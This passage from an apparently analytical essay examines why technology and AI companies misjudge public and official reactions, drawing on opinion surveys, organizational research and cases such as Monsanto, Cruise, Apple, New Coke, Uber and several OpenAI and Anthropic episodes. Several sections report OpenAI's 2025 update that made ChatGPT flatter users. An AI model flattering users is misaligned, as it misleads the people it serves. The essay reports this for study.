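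The survey's subject, AI with subjective experience, is also far removed from how people react to a product or a law. The same survey found a larger difference on policy. 41 percent of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17 percent of researchers. To foresee a backlash, a company would need to estimate the public's views on policy correctly, but the participants guessed one another's forecasts, not their policy views.

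### Politicians misread voters too

If technical people are unusually bad at reading the public, other elites should be better at it. Politicians have the strongest reason to judge public opinion accurately, because they can lose their jobs if they are wrong.

For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) collected 3,765 American politicians' estimates of opinion in their own districts on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, state-level politicians of both parties greatly overestimated how many of their constituents supported conservative policies. According to an earlier version of the study, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, conservative politicians overestimated their constituents' conservatism by more than 20 percentage points, and liberal politicians by several points.

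An error of 20 points can make a politician mistake minority support for majority support. If 40 percent of a district supported a conservative policy, a typical conservative politician would have guessed more than 60 percent and might have voted for it believing that voters wanted it. A follow-up survey found that campaigns and elections did not lead politicians to correct their mistakes.

Later studies have found the same bias in several countries, but one suggests that the usual method exaggerates it. In *Beyond the mean*, Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) confirmed the bias among more than 1,800 Canadian municipal politicians by comparing their estimates with about 94,000 survey responses from citizens. They then ran an experiment in which 788 politicians placed their average constituent on a left-right scale and also drew how all their constituents were spread along it. The averages of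 the drawings contained half as much conservative bias as the single estimates. Dias and colleagues believe drawing makes politicians think harder and suits the way they already picture voters, as a collection of different groups.

The drawings also suggest that some of the error comes from what psychologists call *projection*, here the habit of thinking first of people like oneself. Politicians began by placing constituents whose views were close to their own. Projection adds to the general tendency to think voters are conservative among right-wing politicians and partly offsets it among left-wing ones. Nobody has fully explained the general tendency. Broockman and Skovron suggested that conservative voters might contact politicians more often, but later research did not support this.

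Unelected elites also seem to project their views onto the public. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Elites Misperceive the Public*, the political scientist Alexander Furnas described research in which government officials, lobbyists and people in the media thought the public agreed with them more than it did. Some of these people advise technology companies, and many of the policy staff who might warn engineers about public opinion come from the same professions.

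### How much technical training explains

These studies can't be used to rank AI researchers against politicians, because the researchers estimated the chance of conscious machines and the politicians estimated support for laws. No published survey seems to have compared how accurately AI engineers, company policy staff, legislators and journalists predict the results of the same poll. Such a survey would be cheap, and their predictions could be checked against Pew's figures on AI.

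There is little evidence that technical training by itself makes people misread the public. It does not fully explain why AI researchers' views differ from the public's, either. About 30 percent of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other public respondents. That group was only about 60 people, so the survey could have missed a modest difference, but the result suggests that working on AI matters more than being technical.

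People who work on AI also disagree with one another. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of female experts. Sixty percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts in business. Together with the UCL finding that researchers in companies more often think the public worries too much, this suggests that employers influence researchers' views. People who already trust companies may also be more likely to work for them.

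A technical education might still encourage people to mistakenly expect that correct information will settle an argument. The UCL answers are consistent with that, as is the finding that scientists who talk to the public mostly want to inform it. But the UCL survey had no comparison group of lawyers or marketing staff, and in the GM crops study, officials and consumer campaigners held many of the same beliefs about the public as scientists did.

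AI developers could still misread the public more than other elites do, even if they understand people just as well. When people assume that the public thinks as their own circle does, their error grows with how unusual that circle is. If one of Pew's experts had assumed that the public felt as other experts did, they would have guessed that 56 percent were in favor of AI, which is 39 points too high. A legislator whose friends were closer to the average voter could have made the same kind of assumption and been only a few points off. Mark Zuckerberg seems to have made a similar mistake when he expected Facebook's members to love News Feed because its staff did.

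It is unclear whether AI researchers project their views in this way. In the survey on machine feelings they did not, since their own median estimate was 25 percent and they typically guessed 50 percent for the public. If projection is the main problem on other questions, a company could correct much of it by reading polls before making decisions, whatever its staff had studied.

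## Organizational features that recur across the cases

Technical training by itself explains little of the record, so part of the cause may lie in how companies test products, measure success and handle bad news. The table compares the eight cases on six such features. "Documented" means that records from the time or the participants' own admissions show the feature. "Inferred" means that the company's behavior suggests it. "Absent" means that the public record shows no sign of it, though private papers might. When the evidence concerns only one of two companies in a case, the table names that company.

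| Case | Tested mainly on insiders | Proxy metric left out the objection | Hurried by a rival or deadline | Internal warning overruled or not passed on | Critics treated as hostile or ignorant | Policy staff absent, late or sharing the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monsanto in Europe | Absent | Inferred | Absent | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Facebook News Feed and Google Buzz | Documented | Documented (Google) | Documented (Google) | Absent | Documented | Absent |
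| Apple photo scanning | Absent | Documented | Absent | Absent | Documented | Inferred |
| Cruise | Absent | Absent | Inferred | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| OpenAI products, 2025 | Absent | Documented | Absent | Documented | Absent | Inferred |
| Pentagon contracts | Absent | Absent | Documented (OpenAI) | Absent | Inferred | Inferred (OpenAI) |
| Fable and Mythos shutdown | Absent | Documented | Inferred | Absent | Documented | Inferred |
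| Data centers and state laws | Absent | Inferred | Absent | Absent | Documented | Inferred |

The most common feature is treating critics as hostile or ignorant, with clear evidence in six cases. The next is relying on a metric that did not capture what people objected to, with clear evidence in four. There is clear evidence of relying on insider testing only at Facebook and Google. Nearly the opposite happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update, when in-house testers sensed a problem that did not show up in the company's test on real users.

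Clear evidence of an overruled or lost warning exists only for Monsanto, Cruise and OpenAI. In those cases an insider, an investigator or the company itself later explained how the decision was made, so the other companies may have had warnings that were never disclosed. Most entries in the last column are "inferred" because lawyers and lobbyists plainly took part in these decisions, but few of their private forecasts are public.

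Even the Cruise row, which has the most evidence, is incomplete. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the law firm worked for both Cruise and General Motors, yet its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

The table covers only failures, and successful launches may have the same features just as often. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) observed in *Owning Ethics* that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so outsiders seldom hear about warnings that stopped a launch.

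### Correcting critics instead of answering them

Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at a technology company or had made it a personal mission. Their companies had more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. The researchers also drew on their own fieldwork, and identified three beliefs that shape how such companies respond to criticism:

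- *Meritocracy* is the belief that people who succeed at building technology can also handle whatever else comes up, including ethics.
- *Technological solutionism* is the belief that social problems have technical solutions.
- *Market fundamentalism* is the belief that the market will reward the best products, which makes it hard to justify anything that hurts profits.

Meritocracy most directly affects how companies treat critics. Some companies treated their engineers as the best judges of whether a feared harm was technically realistic, so the engineers were free to dismiss it. Officials who got technical details wrong were easy to ignore.

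Critics usually get something wrong, and a company's staff are most likely to notice. The first news reports blamed Cruise's car for an impact that another driver had caused, the groups that wrote to Apple were wrong about opting out, and some opponents of data centers exaggerated the centers' water use. In each case the company or its allies could correct a real error, and doing so probably felt like answering the criticism. But the corrections did not address the fact that Cruise's car had dragged the pedestrian, or what governments might demand of Apple.

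Some criticism deserves a rebuttal. Anthropic had a strong technical case in June 2026, and if it made a mistake, it was expecting that case to settle the matter with the officials.

Metcalf and colleagues did not measure how widespread the three beliefs are. Their interviewees cared about ethics and probably noticed their colleagues' faults more than most employees would. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed, so they cannot show how OpenAI or Anthropic work now.

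### What engineering degrees contribute

The sociologist Erin Cech has some of the best evidence that engineers learn to set social questions aside. According to eCampus News' *Technology and a 'culture of disengagement'* (2014), she surveyed more than 300 students at four universities, starting in 2003 and continuing throughout their engineering education. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, Cech tracked four beliefs about public welfare and whether the students' programs emphasized such concerns. The students came to care less about public welfare during their degrees.

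UNC Charlotte's summary of the findings, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, adds that students saw ethics, social issues and policy as less central to their programs than math and science. The four schools had very different histories and missions, but their students' beliefs varied little. Some schools emphasized social questions more than others, but this did not readily lead to greater concern among their students.

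Cech told NSPE, the American society of professional engineers, that the decline was not a matter of "cold-hearted people". One cause she named was *depoliticization*, the belief that technical work can and should stay separate from politics and culture. This belief could help explain Apple's response in 2021. An engineer who held it might think that an error rate of one in a trillion answered the criticism, and that other people should deal with what governments might later demand.

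Cech's findings have limits as an explanation of misjudgment. Students of any subject may become less idealistic as they grow older and start looking for work, and the students she studied began their degrees more than twenty years ago. Most importantly, she measured how much they cared about the public, not how well they could predict its reactions. An engineer who cares little about the public might still predict a protest accurately.

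Engineering culture also cannot explain errors by people who are not engineers, such as the lawyers and government affairs staff who planned Cruise's briefings. Depoliticization might keep a technical team from raising a political problem, but companies hire policy staff to raise such problems.

### How a metric crowds out an objection

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens to warnings inside technology companies. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former members of responsible-AI teams, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. Interviewees usually found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but they struggled because launches came first, targets rewarded other things, and companies kept reorganizing their teams.

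Technology companies often set a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge employees by how much they improve it. Anyone who wants to delay or restrict a product then has to show that the product will hurt that metric. One intern's team could restrict a feature only by proving that the company would lose more money by leaving it alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong, partly because the company's data systems were not built to collect it.

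Suppose a company tests a feature on 100,000 people, and it makes 1,000 more of them return each day. It also exposes one person in 5,000, or 20 people, to something frightening, such as a violent former partner learning where they work. Even if all 20 delete the app at once, the test still shows a gain of 980 users, so the company could run the test perfectly and never learn what happened to those 20 people. A larger test would not help, because the gains and losses would grow in the same proportion.

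Engineers who ask for a numerical target can also end up answering a different question. When ethics staff showed engineers how a model performed for different groups, some asked what score they needed, such as 80 or 85 percent. Often there was no legal standard, and the answer depended on what fairness meant for that product. Apple met its precise target for false alarms, but its critics could not use a score to decide which governments to trust.

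Ali and colleagues also found that teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when major changes would delay the launch. One director told them he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because problems rarely surfaced, though academics had repeatedly criticized the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

The interviewees were not a random sample. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who talked may have been unusually frustrated, although those who stayed silent may have had worse stories. The interviewees' job was also to prevent harm, which is related to predicting public reactions but not the same.

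A much larger body of research supports the finding about priorities. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry staff published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them reported that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Companies that involved users usually did so after settling a product's main features, and heard from them indirectly through design researchers or customer support. A company that works this way may learn that people dislike a setting, but it is unlikely to learn in time that they dislike the idea of the product.

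Companies have improved since the earliest of these studies. Deng and colleagues found that before 2022 many developers had never considered whether their systems were fair, while more recent studies describe specialist jobs, internal rules and regular testing. But 106 of the 161 studies relied on interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so most of this evidence is what employees told researchers. Little of it concerns the leading AI labs.

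### How a warning loses its force

The anthropologist Josh Kaplan worked inside large companies and noticed that products went to market even when research had shown that they would probably fail. In Kaplan (2017), in *When 'The Emperor Has No Clothes'*, he describes what can happen to a warning on its way to the top:

1. A researcher finds a serious problem and writes it up.
2. Each layer of managers between the researcher and the chief executive checks the report. One senior executive told Kaplan to replace the word "obstacle" with "opportunity" throughout a draft.
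3. Someone condenses the report until the problem takes up a bullet point or two in another person's document.
4. The executive reads the bullet point and cannot tell how serious the problem is.

Kaplan thinks many employees know that a product is in trouble but keep quiet because they fear disapproval or losing their jobs. He cites experiments in which people judged simple facts, such as which lines on a page were closest together. People answering alone were right 99 percent of the time, but about a third repeated a wrong answer when strangers gave it first. Kaplan's own evidence comes from his career and an unstated number of interviews, and he was describing large, hierarchical American corporations.

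Cruise's warning also lost its most important fact as it was passed on. The chief operating officer told other senior leaders that the car had moved again but not that the woman was underneath, and nobody told the paralegal who updated the federal regulator that the report needed to mention the dragging. An engineer had spoken up within hours, and Cruise found that more than 100 employees knew before the briefings began, so fear does not explain this well. With so many people informed, each could assume that someone else would tell the regulators.

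Managers at the other two companies received warnings but discounted them. Monsanto's headquarters heard from its European staff but decided that the opposition was marginal. OpenAI's managers heard their testers' doubts about the flattering update but gave more weight to the test results. A better way to pass on bad news would have helped Cruise, but probably not OpenAI, whose managers already knew of the testers' doubts.

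Some employees also take a personal risk when they give a warning. One ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues left his company because he expected to have to tell teams to stop a launch, without any protection for himself. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalized groups, who were often the most committed to the work. This may be one reason testing on employees misses harms. Any Google employees who had reason to hide from someone may have been best placed to see the danger in Buzz but least willing to explain to colleagues how they knew.

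Frequent reorganizations make all this worse. A warning often depends on a personal relationship with someone on the product team, and a reorganization can break that relationship. The intern who had to prove that a feature lost money had three bosses in three months, and found it hard to learn what others had already tried.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic share with the older companies

OpenAI and Anthropic share several of these habits with the older companies. Both judged a release by a measure that did not capture the problem people later objected to. OpenAI used ratings and return visits, and Anthropic used the search for a universal jailbreak. Both answered political objections partly with technical facts, as Apple had. Both employed people with government experience, as Cruise did, and were still surprised by the reaction.

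The AI labs differ from the older companies in how they talk about their products. Monsanto promised safety, and a later chief executive admitted that the company had expected people simply to trust it. Facebook and Google mostly promised convenience. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that AI could do great harm, so they cannot easily dismiss the public's fears as ignorance. But officials can use these warnings against the companies, as they did with Anthropic in June 2026.

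AI labs also depend heavily on governments, as other companies have. Monsanto needed European approval for each crop, and Cruise needed state permits to carry passengers. Anthropic's position was unusual because one government played so many roles. Between February and June 2026, the American government was its customer, punished it for refusing contract terms, tested its models and then restricted their export. Officials in one of these roles knew about disputes in the others, so a company can easily misread these disputes if it treats each one separately.

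AI labs might also seem quicker to reverse their decisions. The dates support this only in part.

| Decision | First significant change | Days later |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook launches News Feed, 2006 | New privacy controls | 3 |
| Google launches Buzz, 2010 | Easier ways to hide contact lists | 2 |
| Apple announces photo scanning, 2021 | Launch postponed | 29 |
| OpenAI releases the flattering update, 2025 | New instructions to reduce flattery | 2 |
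| OpenAI removes GPT-4o, 2025 | Promise to restore it for paying users | 1 |
| OpenAI launches Sora 2 with an opt-out rule, 2025 | Promise of finer controls for owners | 3 |
| OpenAI announces its Pentagon contract, 2026 | New limits on surveillance | 3 |

OpenAI reversed much faster than Apple or Monsanto, but no faster than Facebook or Google. Google apologized for Buzz four days after launching it, as the L.A. Times' *Google makes more changes to Buzz to address privacy concerns* (2010) reported. Companies that run online services can change them quickly, whether or not they make AI. Anthropic does not fit this pattern of fast reversal. It never gave up its two limits on military use, and it added a new classifier to Fable only after the government forced the model offline.

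### Product launches and politics fail differently

OpenAI's product decisions and the AI labs' dealings with governments went wrong in different ways. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT, it had a great deal of data about its users, but the data didn't cover what they would object to. Users complained within hours, and OpenAI could fix most of the problem itself. It could also apply what it learned to the next update, which would come soon.

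A company dealing with officials has little data, because it cannot test a contract on a sample of them and compare their reactions. It has to interpret a few people who may disagree with each other, change their minds, or have reasons they do not disclose. If it misjudges them, it often cannot reverse the outcome. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o, but only the government could lift the order on Fable.

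Product managers and researchers make most launch decisions, and policy staff may hear about them late. In disputes with governments, chief executives and policy staff are involved from the start, so any misjudgment is more likely to be their own, as it was at Cruise.

Launching Sora 2 also meant negotiating with film studios, which were not its users. The data center campaigns had the same difficulty on a larger scale, since most people who live near a proposed site are not the developer's customers.

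### Staged release

A company that releases a product to a few people first can discover problems while they are still small. Google skipped this step for Buzz. OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small group of users, and the results encouraged the company to release it to everyone. A staged release therefore helps only if the company collects information about what people might dislike.

The choice of early users can also cause problems. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations first, a cautious approach that many critics of AI companies would support, but officials grew suspicious because of who was on the list.

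After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model early and give feedback. Volunteers can describe what bothers them, which a count of return visits does not show. But they are likely to be enthusiasts who enjoy new models, so they would have been poor guides to how people who wanted to keep an old one would react.

### Outside advisers and public input

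In 1999, Monsanto gave up sterile-seed technology after an outside critic, Gordon Conway, advised it to in a speech to its directors. But its soy had reached Europe about three years earlier.

Companies that want to get outside advice earlier face practical obstacles. According to Deng and colleagues, some teams wanted experts to help evaluate their models but could not afford them or fit them into the schedule. Senior managers were often reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders. Nineteen of the 161 studies proposed new tools for particular products, industries or stages of development. Researchers designed many of these with company staff, which may make the tools easier to use but does not bring in the people who might object to the product.

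Public votes and surveys have produced little so far. In 2009, too few Facebook members voted on its terms for the result to bind the company. Anthropic's poll of Americans in late 2025 could measure how people felt about AI but not how Pentagon negotiators or Commerce Department officials would react to a refusal. Focus groups like those in the European study of modified crops are better for finding out why people object, but none of the companies in the eight cases is known to have run one before its decision. Greenberg's focus groups for Monsanto took place after the soy had arrived.

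### Giving staff the power to stop a launch

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. It also promised to announce small changes and explain known limitations. Three months later it removed GPT-4o without notice. The promises had concerned the behavior of new models, and OpenAI apparently did not apply the same caution to removing an old one. It did give notice before retiring GPT-4o for good in February 2026.

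Some AI companies also promise to protect employees who raise concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' published safety policies. Anthropic received 90 percent for its reporting rules, which let staff anonymously report breaches of its safety policy, protect them from retaliation, and rule out contracts that would discourage them from publicly criticizing its safety record. For building attention to risk into everyday work, Anthropic received 50 percent and the chipmaker Nvidia received the highest score, 75 percent. These scores measure written promises, not whether employees use the channels or managers listen. The channels are also mainly for reporting policy breaches, which do not include an employee's concern that users will hate a new feature.

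Written procedures can fail under pressure, as Cruise's playbook for serious incidents did. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past technological disasters, warns against treating a safety culture as something a company can simply install. It compares such a culture to the custom that lets a junior pilot overrule a senior one for safety reasons, which works only if the junior pilot believes the airline will support the decision. Metcalf and colleagues similarly worried that ethics checklists can leave a team thinking it has dealt with a problem because it has filled in a form.

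Internal warnings may carry more weight when backed by law than when backed by promises. In many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, employees persuaded managers to fund responsible-AI work by pointing to existing or expected regulation. The FTC's settlement with Google over Buzz went further by making a privacy program compulsory. Such rules make managers consider objections that lawmakers have already written down. They help less with new objections, such as users' grief for a chatbot.

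## Other explanations of the same record

Habits such as trusting the wrong metric or dismissing critics recur across the eight cases, but recurrence alone does not show that they caused the misjudgments. Some companies may have expected the reaction and accepted it. Some reactions may have come from small groups, or from officials whose behavior nobody could have predicted. Developers have also made the opposite mistake, expecting less enthusiasm or more hostility than they got.

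### What a list of failures leaves out

A list of technology companies' failures cannot show that these companies misjudge people more often than banks or food companies do, because it leaves out those industries. It also leaves out successful launches, so it cannot show whether a common habit causes failures.

Suppose technology companies launch 1,000 products in a year, and 40 of them provoke a backlash. Suppose also that managers dismiss their critics as ignorant in 95 percent of launches, whether or not a backlash follows.

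| | Backlash | No backlash | Share that provoked a backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers dismissed critics | 38 | 912 | 4% |
| Managers did not | 2 | 48 | 4% |

Dismissing critics makes no difference here. But a researcher who picked eight of the 40 failures at random would have almost a two-in-three chance of finding that habit in all eight, and could easily blame it for the failures.

Now suppose that managers dismissed critics in the same 38 failures but in only 480 of the 960 launches that went well. A backlash would then follow 38 of the 518 launches where managers dismissed critics, or 7.3 percent, and 2 of the 482 where they did not, or 0.4 percent. Dismissing critics would go with a risk about 18 times as high, but the 40 failures would look exactly the same as before. Telling whether the habit is harmless or dangerous therefore requires data on the successful launches.

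Treating critics as hostile or ignorant was the most common feature of the eight real cases compared, with clear evidence in six. This would not distinguish them from successful launches if managers do the same in three quarters of those. They may well do so, since people who worked on ethics at large technology companies described similar attitudes as part of the culture.

Selection matters less where records show how a particular error came about. Cruise's messages show how news of the dragging failed to reach regulators, and OpenAI admitted that it had trusted a user test over its own testers' doubts. Other companies may have the same habits and avoid trouble, but at these two the habits led to errors. Selection is a bigger problem for Apple, the Fable shutdown and the data center campaigns, because little is public about how those decisions were made and any explanation relies more on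 their resemblance to the other cases.

### New Coke

The soft drink company Coca-Cola made a similar mistake in 1985. On April 23, it replaced the formula of its main drink with a sweeter one. Its lead over Pepsi had been shrinking for 15 years, and nearly 200,000 people had taken part in taste tests that favored the new formula, according to the company's own history, *New Coke*. Time quotes the chief executive, Roberto Goizueta, calling the change "the surest move ever made". Coca-Cola brought the old formula back 79 days after the change.

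The taste tests measured which drink people preferred, but not how they would feel when the old one disappeared from the shops. Many customers minded that more than the taste of its replacement. OpenAI made the same error when it replaced GPT-4o and assumed people would be happy to get a better model.

Coca-Cola had also received a warning. About one tester in ten was angry at the idea of a new Coke and talked of giving up the drink, and in focus groups they swayed others. Managers gave more weight to surveys, which were less negative.

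Goizueta had a degree in chemical engineering, but marketing executives ran the New Coke project and consumer research drove the decision. The case therefore supports the idea that organizational habits cause misjudgments and weakens the idea that technical people are especially prone to them. However, it is a single case, known because it failed, so it doesn't show how often soft drink companies make such misjudgments.

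The company may have been more aware of the risks than Goizueta's public confidence suggested. Mother Jones' *New Coke Didn’t Fail. It Was Murdered* reports that its planners had compared the launch to the Allied invasion of Europe in 1944 and stressed the need to understand the risks clearly. Executives expected a small, vocal group to object, but misjudged how strongly it would influence everyone else. Ten years later, Goizueta praised the decision as "taking intelligent risks". The planning document is better evidence for that description than his speech, because the planners did not yet know the outcome.

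### Uber and the fights it expected

Some companies plan for a fight. When the ride-hailing company Uber began, most American cities required taxis to have a special license and strictly limited the number of licenses. Uber often started operating anyway. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, use that term for businesses in which "changing the law is a significant part of the business plan". An earlier draft of the article, Barry and Pollman (2016), describes the method in detail:

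1. The company starts work in a legal gray area or against the rules. Regulators in San Francisco reportedly ordered Uber to stop, and it ignored them. In Paris it paid its drivers' fines.
2. It grows until a ban would anger too many voters. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride. In four years it added almost 12,000 cars in New York, a city with about 13,000 licensed cabs.
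3. When officials act, it asks its customers to complain.

In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed a cap on Uber's growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed 25-minute waits and linked to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan for the time being. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official involved. Within 48 hours, the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave the drivers alone.

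Uber expected these officials to object and had a plan for when they did, so it did not misjudge them. Bloomberg reported in March 2015 that the approach had worked in about 30 North American markets, although Uber also lost some fights. This evidence is also skewed toward successes, because the winners became famous. The music service Napster and the internet television company Aereo both went bankrupt after legal fights over their basic business. In Ohio, a group spent more than $20 million trying to legalize marijuana on terms that would have given its backers a monopoly, and lost at the polls.

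Calculated risk explains some of the eight cases much better than others.

| Case | How well calculated risk explains it |
|---|---|
| Monsanto in Europe | Poorly, because headquarters heard the warnings and did not believe them |
| News Feed and Buzz | Poorly for both launches, but well for Facebook's later changes |
| Apple photo scanning | Partly, because Apple expected noisy critics but gave way to their main argument |
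| Cruise | Poorly for the regulators, whose permits it needed, but better for its silence toward the press |
| OpenAI products, 2025 | Well for Sora 2, but poorly for the flattering update and the sudden removal of GPT-4o |
| Pentagon contracts | Well for Anthropic's final refusal, but poorly for OpenAI's contract |
| Fable and Mythos shutdown | Partly, because Anthropic expected jailbreaks but apparently not an export order |
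| Data centers and state laws | Well for the donors who paid for the lobbying, less well for the companies that needed towns to agree |

Uber's method also depends on conditions that most of these companies did not meet. Barry and Pollman argue that it works best for a business that can add users quickly, contact them easily and appeal to a broad public. Monsanto had no direct contact with shoppers. Anthropic gained many users in February 2026, but their support did not stop the Pentagon from designating the company a supply chain risk.

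Data center developers have the business least suited to rallying customers in a local political fight. Airbnb, the home-rental company where Chris Lehane worked before OpenAI, spent $8.4 million defeating a San Francisco measure that would have limited short-term rentals, and more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on 285,000 doors. Airbnb could call on hosts who earned money from rentals and guests who liked staying in them. Hardly anyone in a small Ohio town would lose anything by voting against a data center, because ChatGPT would work just as well if OpenAI built it somewhere else.

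A calculated risk is also easier on the people who take it than on the public. Yishan Wong, an investor and former head of Reddit, argued that it is sensible for a startup to break a minor law to offer something valuable. He thought the worst likely outcome was that lawsuits would destroy the company, which would do its managers little personal harm. Managers who think this way can predict the objections correctly and still ignore them, so better forecasting would not change their decisions.

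### ChatGPT and the opposite error

OpenAI greatly underestimated demand for ChatGPT, its most successful product, which it released on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview" to collect users' feedback. According to a report in The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it had reached a million users within five days.

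The bets are good evidence because the employees placed them before the launch, although the public knows about them from a single employee. Other accounts agree. According to a passage in Willison (2025), OpenAI had decided that fall to shelve the chatbot, but changed its mind after its other ideas failed to catch on with staff. John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's creators, recalled expecting it to gain a much smaller following. Brockman later wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with its next model, GPT-4, Business Insider reported. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI execs shocked by ChatGPT’s popularity* (2023) reports that executives told Fortune they had released ChatGPT as a last resort after earlier setbacks. Hindsight bias would have led them to remember expecting more success than they did, so their surprise is believable.

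A forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten is as much a misjudgment as any in the eight cases, but people rarely call a pleasant surprise a misjudgment. The ChatGPT forecast also contradicts a simple version of the insider explanation, in which developers love their own product and assume that everyone else will too, because ChatGPT's developers thought less of it than the public did.

This explanation fits two of OpenAI's later errors well. The company underestimated its products' appeal when it misjudged how attached people were to GPT-4o and how fast Sora would spread. The explanation does not fit Monsanto, whose managers expected enthusiasm and met hostility, and it is irrelevant to Cruise, whose staff had the crucial facts within hours.

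### Scientists who feared the public's fear

Synthetic biologists design and build genetic material to give living things new abilities. Many of them expected the public to turn against their field, as Europeans had turned against genetically modified crops. Claire Marris calls this "synbiophobia-phobia", a fear of the public's fear of synthetic biology, in *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat* (2015). Marris, who had been one of the PABE researchers, based the article partly on five years of working among synthetic biologists and the officials who supported them.

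In 2009 a British research funder listed "public perceptions and fears" as the main threat to synthetic biology and cited the dispute over genetically modified crops. The evidence did not show a frightened public. In a 2013 American poll, 61 percent of adults thought the field should move forward with more research into its effects, and 34 percent wanted a ban until its risks were better understood. In Britain, 129 people spent 14 hours discussing synthetic biology in 2010, and most gave it conditional support. *Making synthetic biology public* (2014), from Making Science Public, even asked whether there was any public debate about it.

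The British participants asked what the research was for, who would gain from it and how scientists knew they were right. According to Marris, scientific institutions took these questions partly as a request for better risk rules and partly as a request for scientists to show good intentions. Few understood that people were asking who set the research agenda.

Scientists and officials also tended to imagine ordinary citizens as passive and easily swayed by information, and activists as stubborn and able to frighten everyone else. When Evolva faced controversy over vanilla flavoring made with modified yeast, it published a video in which a scientist explains the process to a doubtful woman named Joy, who ends up willing to keep an open mind. Apple's managers seem to have pictured their critics in a similar way when they passed around a warning about a "screeching" minority and planned to explain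 the photo scanning better.

Fear of the public can therefore rest on the deficit model, just as overconfidence can. A developer who accepts that model expects a welcome if they think the public will get the right information, and a backlash if they think activists will reach people first. Either way, the developer does not ask whether people have good reasons for their view. In the American poll, people gave their opinions before and after reading a short description of the field and its possible benefits and risks. Their opinions became slightly more negative after they read it.

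The scientists had some reason for their fear. A third of the public favored a ban, which is a large share, and the poll offered only two choices, so the 61 percent included people with serious doubts. Few people had seen products of synthetic biology by then, and early calm can be misleading, as it was with modified food in Britain. Marris herself expected conflict once products reached the market, partly because the field's defensive efforts had made it more likely. She also had a personal stake in the argument. She had helped write a chapter of a national plan that questioned the obsession with public acceptance, and found "Public acceptability" added as a prominent heading in the final layout.

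Of the eight cases, Cruise is the clearest example of how fear of the public can cause harm. Its staff did not tell reporters that its car had dragged a pedestrian, partly because they wanted to avoid more bad coverage.

### How many people a protest represents

Most people who drank New Coke probably did not share the protesters' opinion of it. By June 1985 Coca-Cola was receiving 1,500 calls a day on its consumer hotline, up from 400 before the change, in a country of more than 200 million people. In the first weeks after the launch, the company's weekly telephone surveys of 900 consumers consistently found that people liked the new drink.

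The most prominent protester was Gay Mullins of Seattle, whose Old Cola Drinkers of America claimed 100,000 members. He failed to tell the two drinks apart on national television. According to Mother Jones, he had hoped that Coca-Cola or Pepsi would buy him out, and he later asked Coca-Cola for $200,000 to endorse the returning formula, but the company declined.

The Mother Jones article defends New Coke and may overstate how much people liked it. People tend to prefer a sweeter drink when they take only a sip, although surveys of customers who had finished their cans gave similar results. Even in the magazine's account, the protest had real effects. Newspapers covered the angriest customers, people with no strong opinion joined in, and the drink's sales leveled off by mid-June.

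Coca-Cola was roughly right about the average customer's taste but wrong about how much a minority would influence the rest. A product can fail this way even when the company correctly predicts that most people will like it.

The idea that protesters don't represent most users explains three of OpenAI's episodes fairly well. The people who mourned GPT-4o and those who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract were a tiny share of its users, and the film studios that objected were not typical users either. This explanation also fits Facebook's News Feed, which most members soon accepted. It doesn't fit Monsanto, because repeated polls showed British opinion turning against genetically modified food, or data centers, because local votes and polls both went against the developers.

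In other cases the number of critics hardly matters. The danger that Buzz created for Harriet Jacobs would have been serious even if nobody else had complained. The officials who dealt with Cruise and Anthropic had the power to withdraw a permit or restrict a model whether or not they represented public opinion.

### Reactions that nobody could have predicted

An accurate forecast can still be followed by a bad result. Suppose a company correctly estimates that each of twenty decisions has a 5 percent chance of provoking a drastic reaction from officials. It should expect one such reaction on average, and when one happens it will look like proof that the company was naive, even though a single event cannot show that a 5 percent estimate was wrong.

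One rough test of whether a reaction was predictable is whether outsiders spotted the problem from the announcement alone. Security researchers explained how governments could misuse Apple's scanning system almost as soon as they heard about it. Users found the danger in Buzz within days, and lawyers saw the copyright risk in Sora's opt-out rule at once. The companies could have heard these objections earlier by asking the same kinds of people, so those reactions were predictable. The test is rough because outsiders who stayed silent may have had the same worry, and wrong guesses are rarely recorded.

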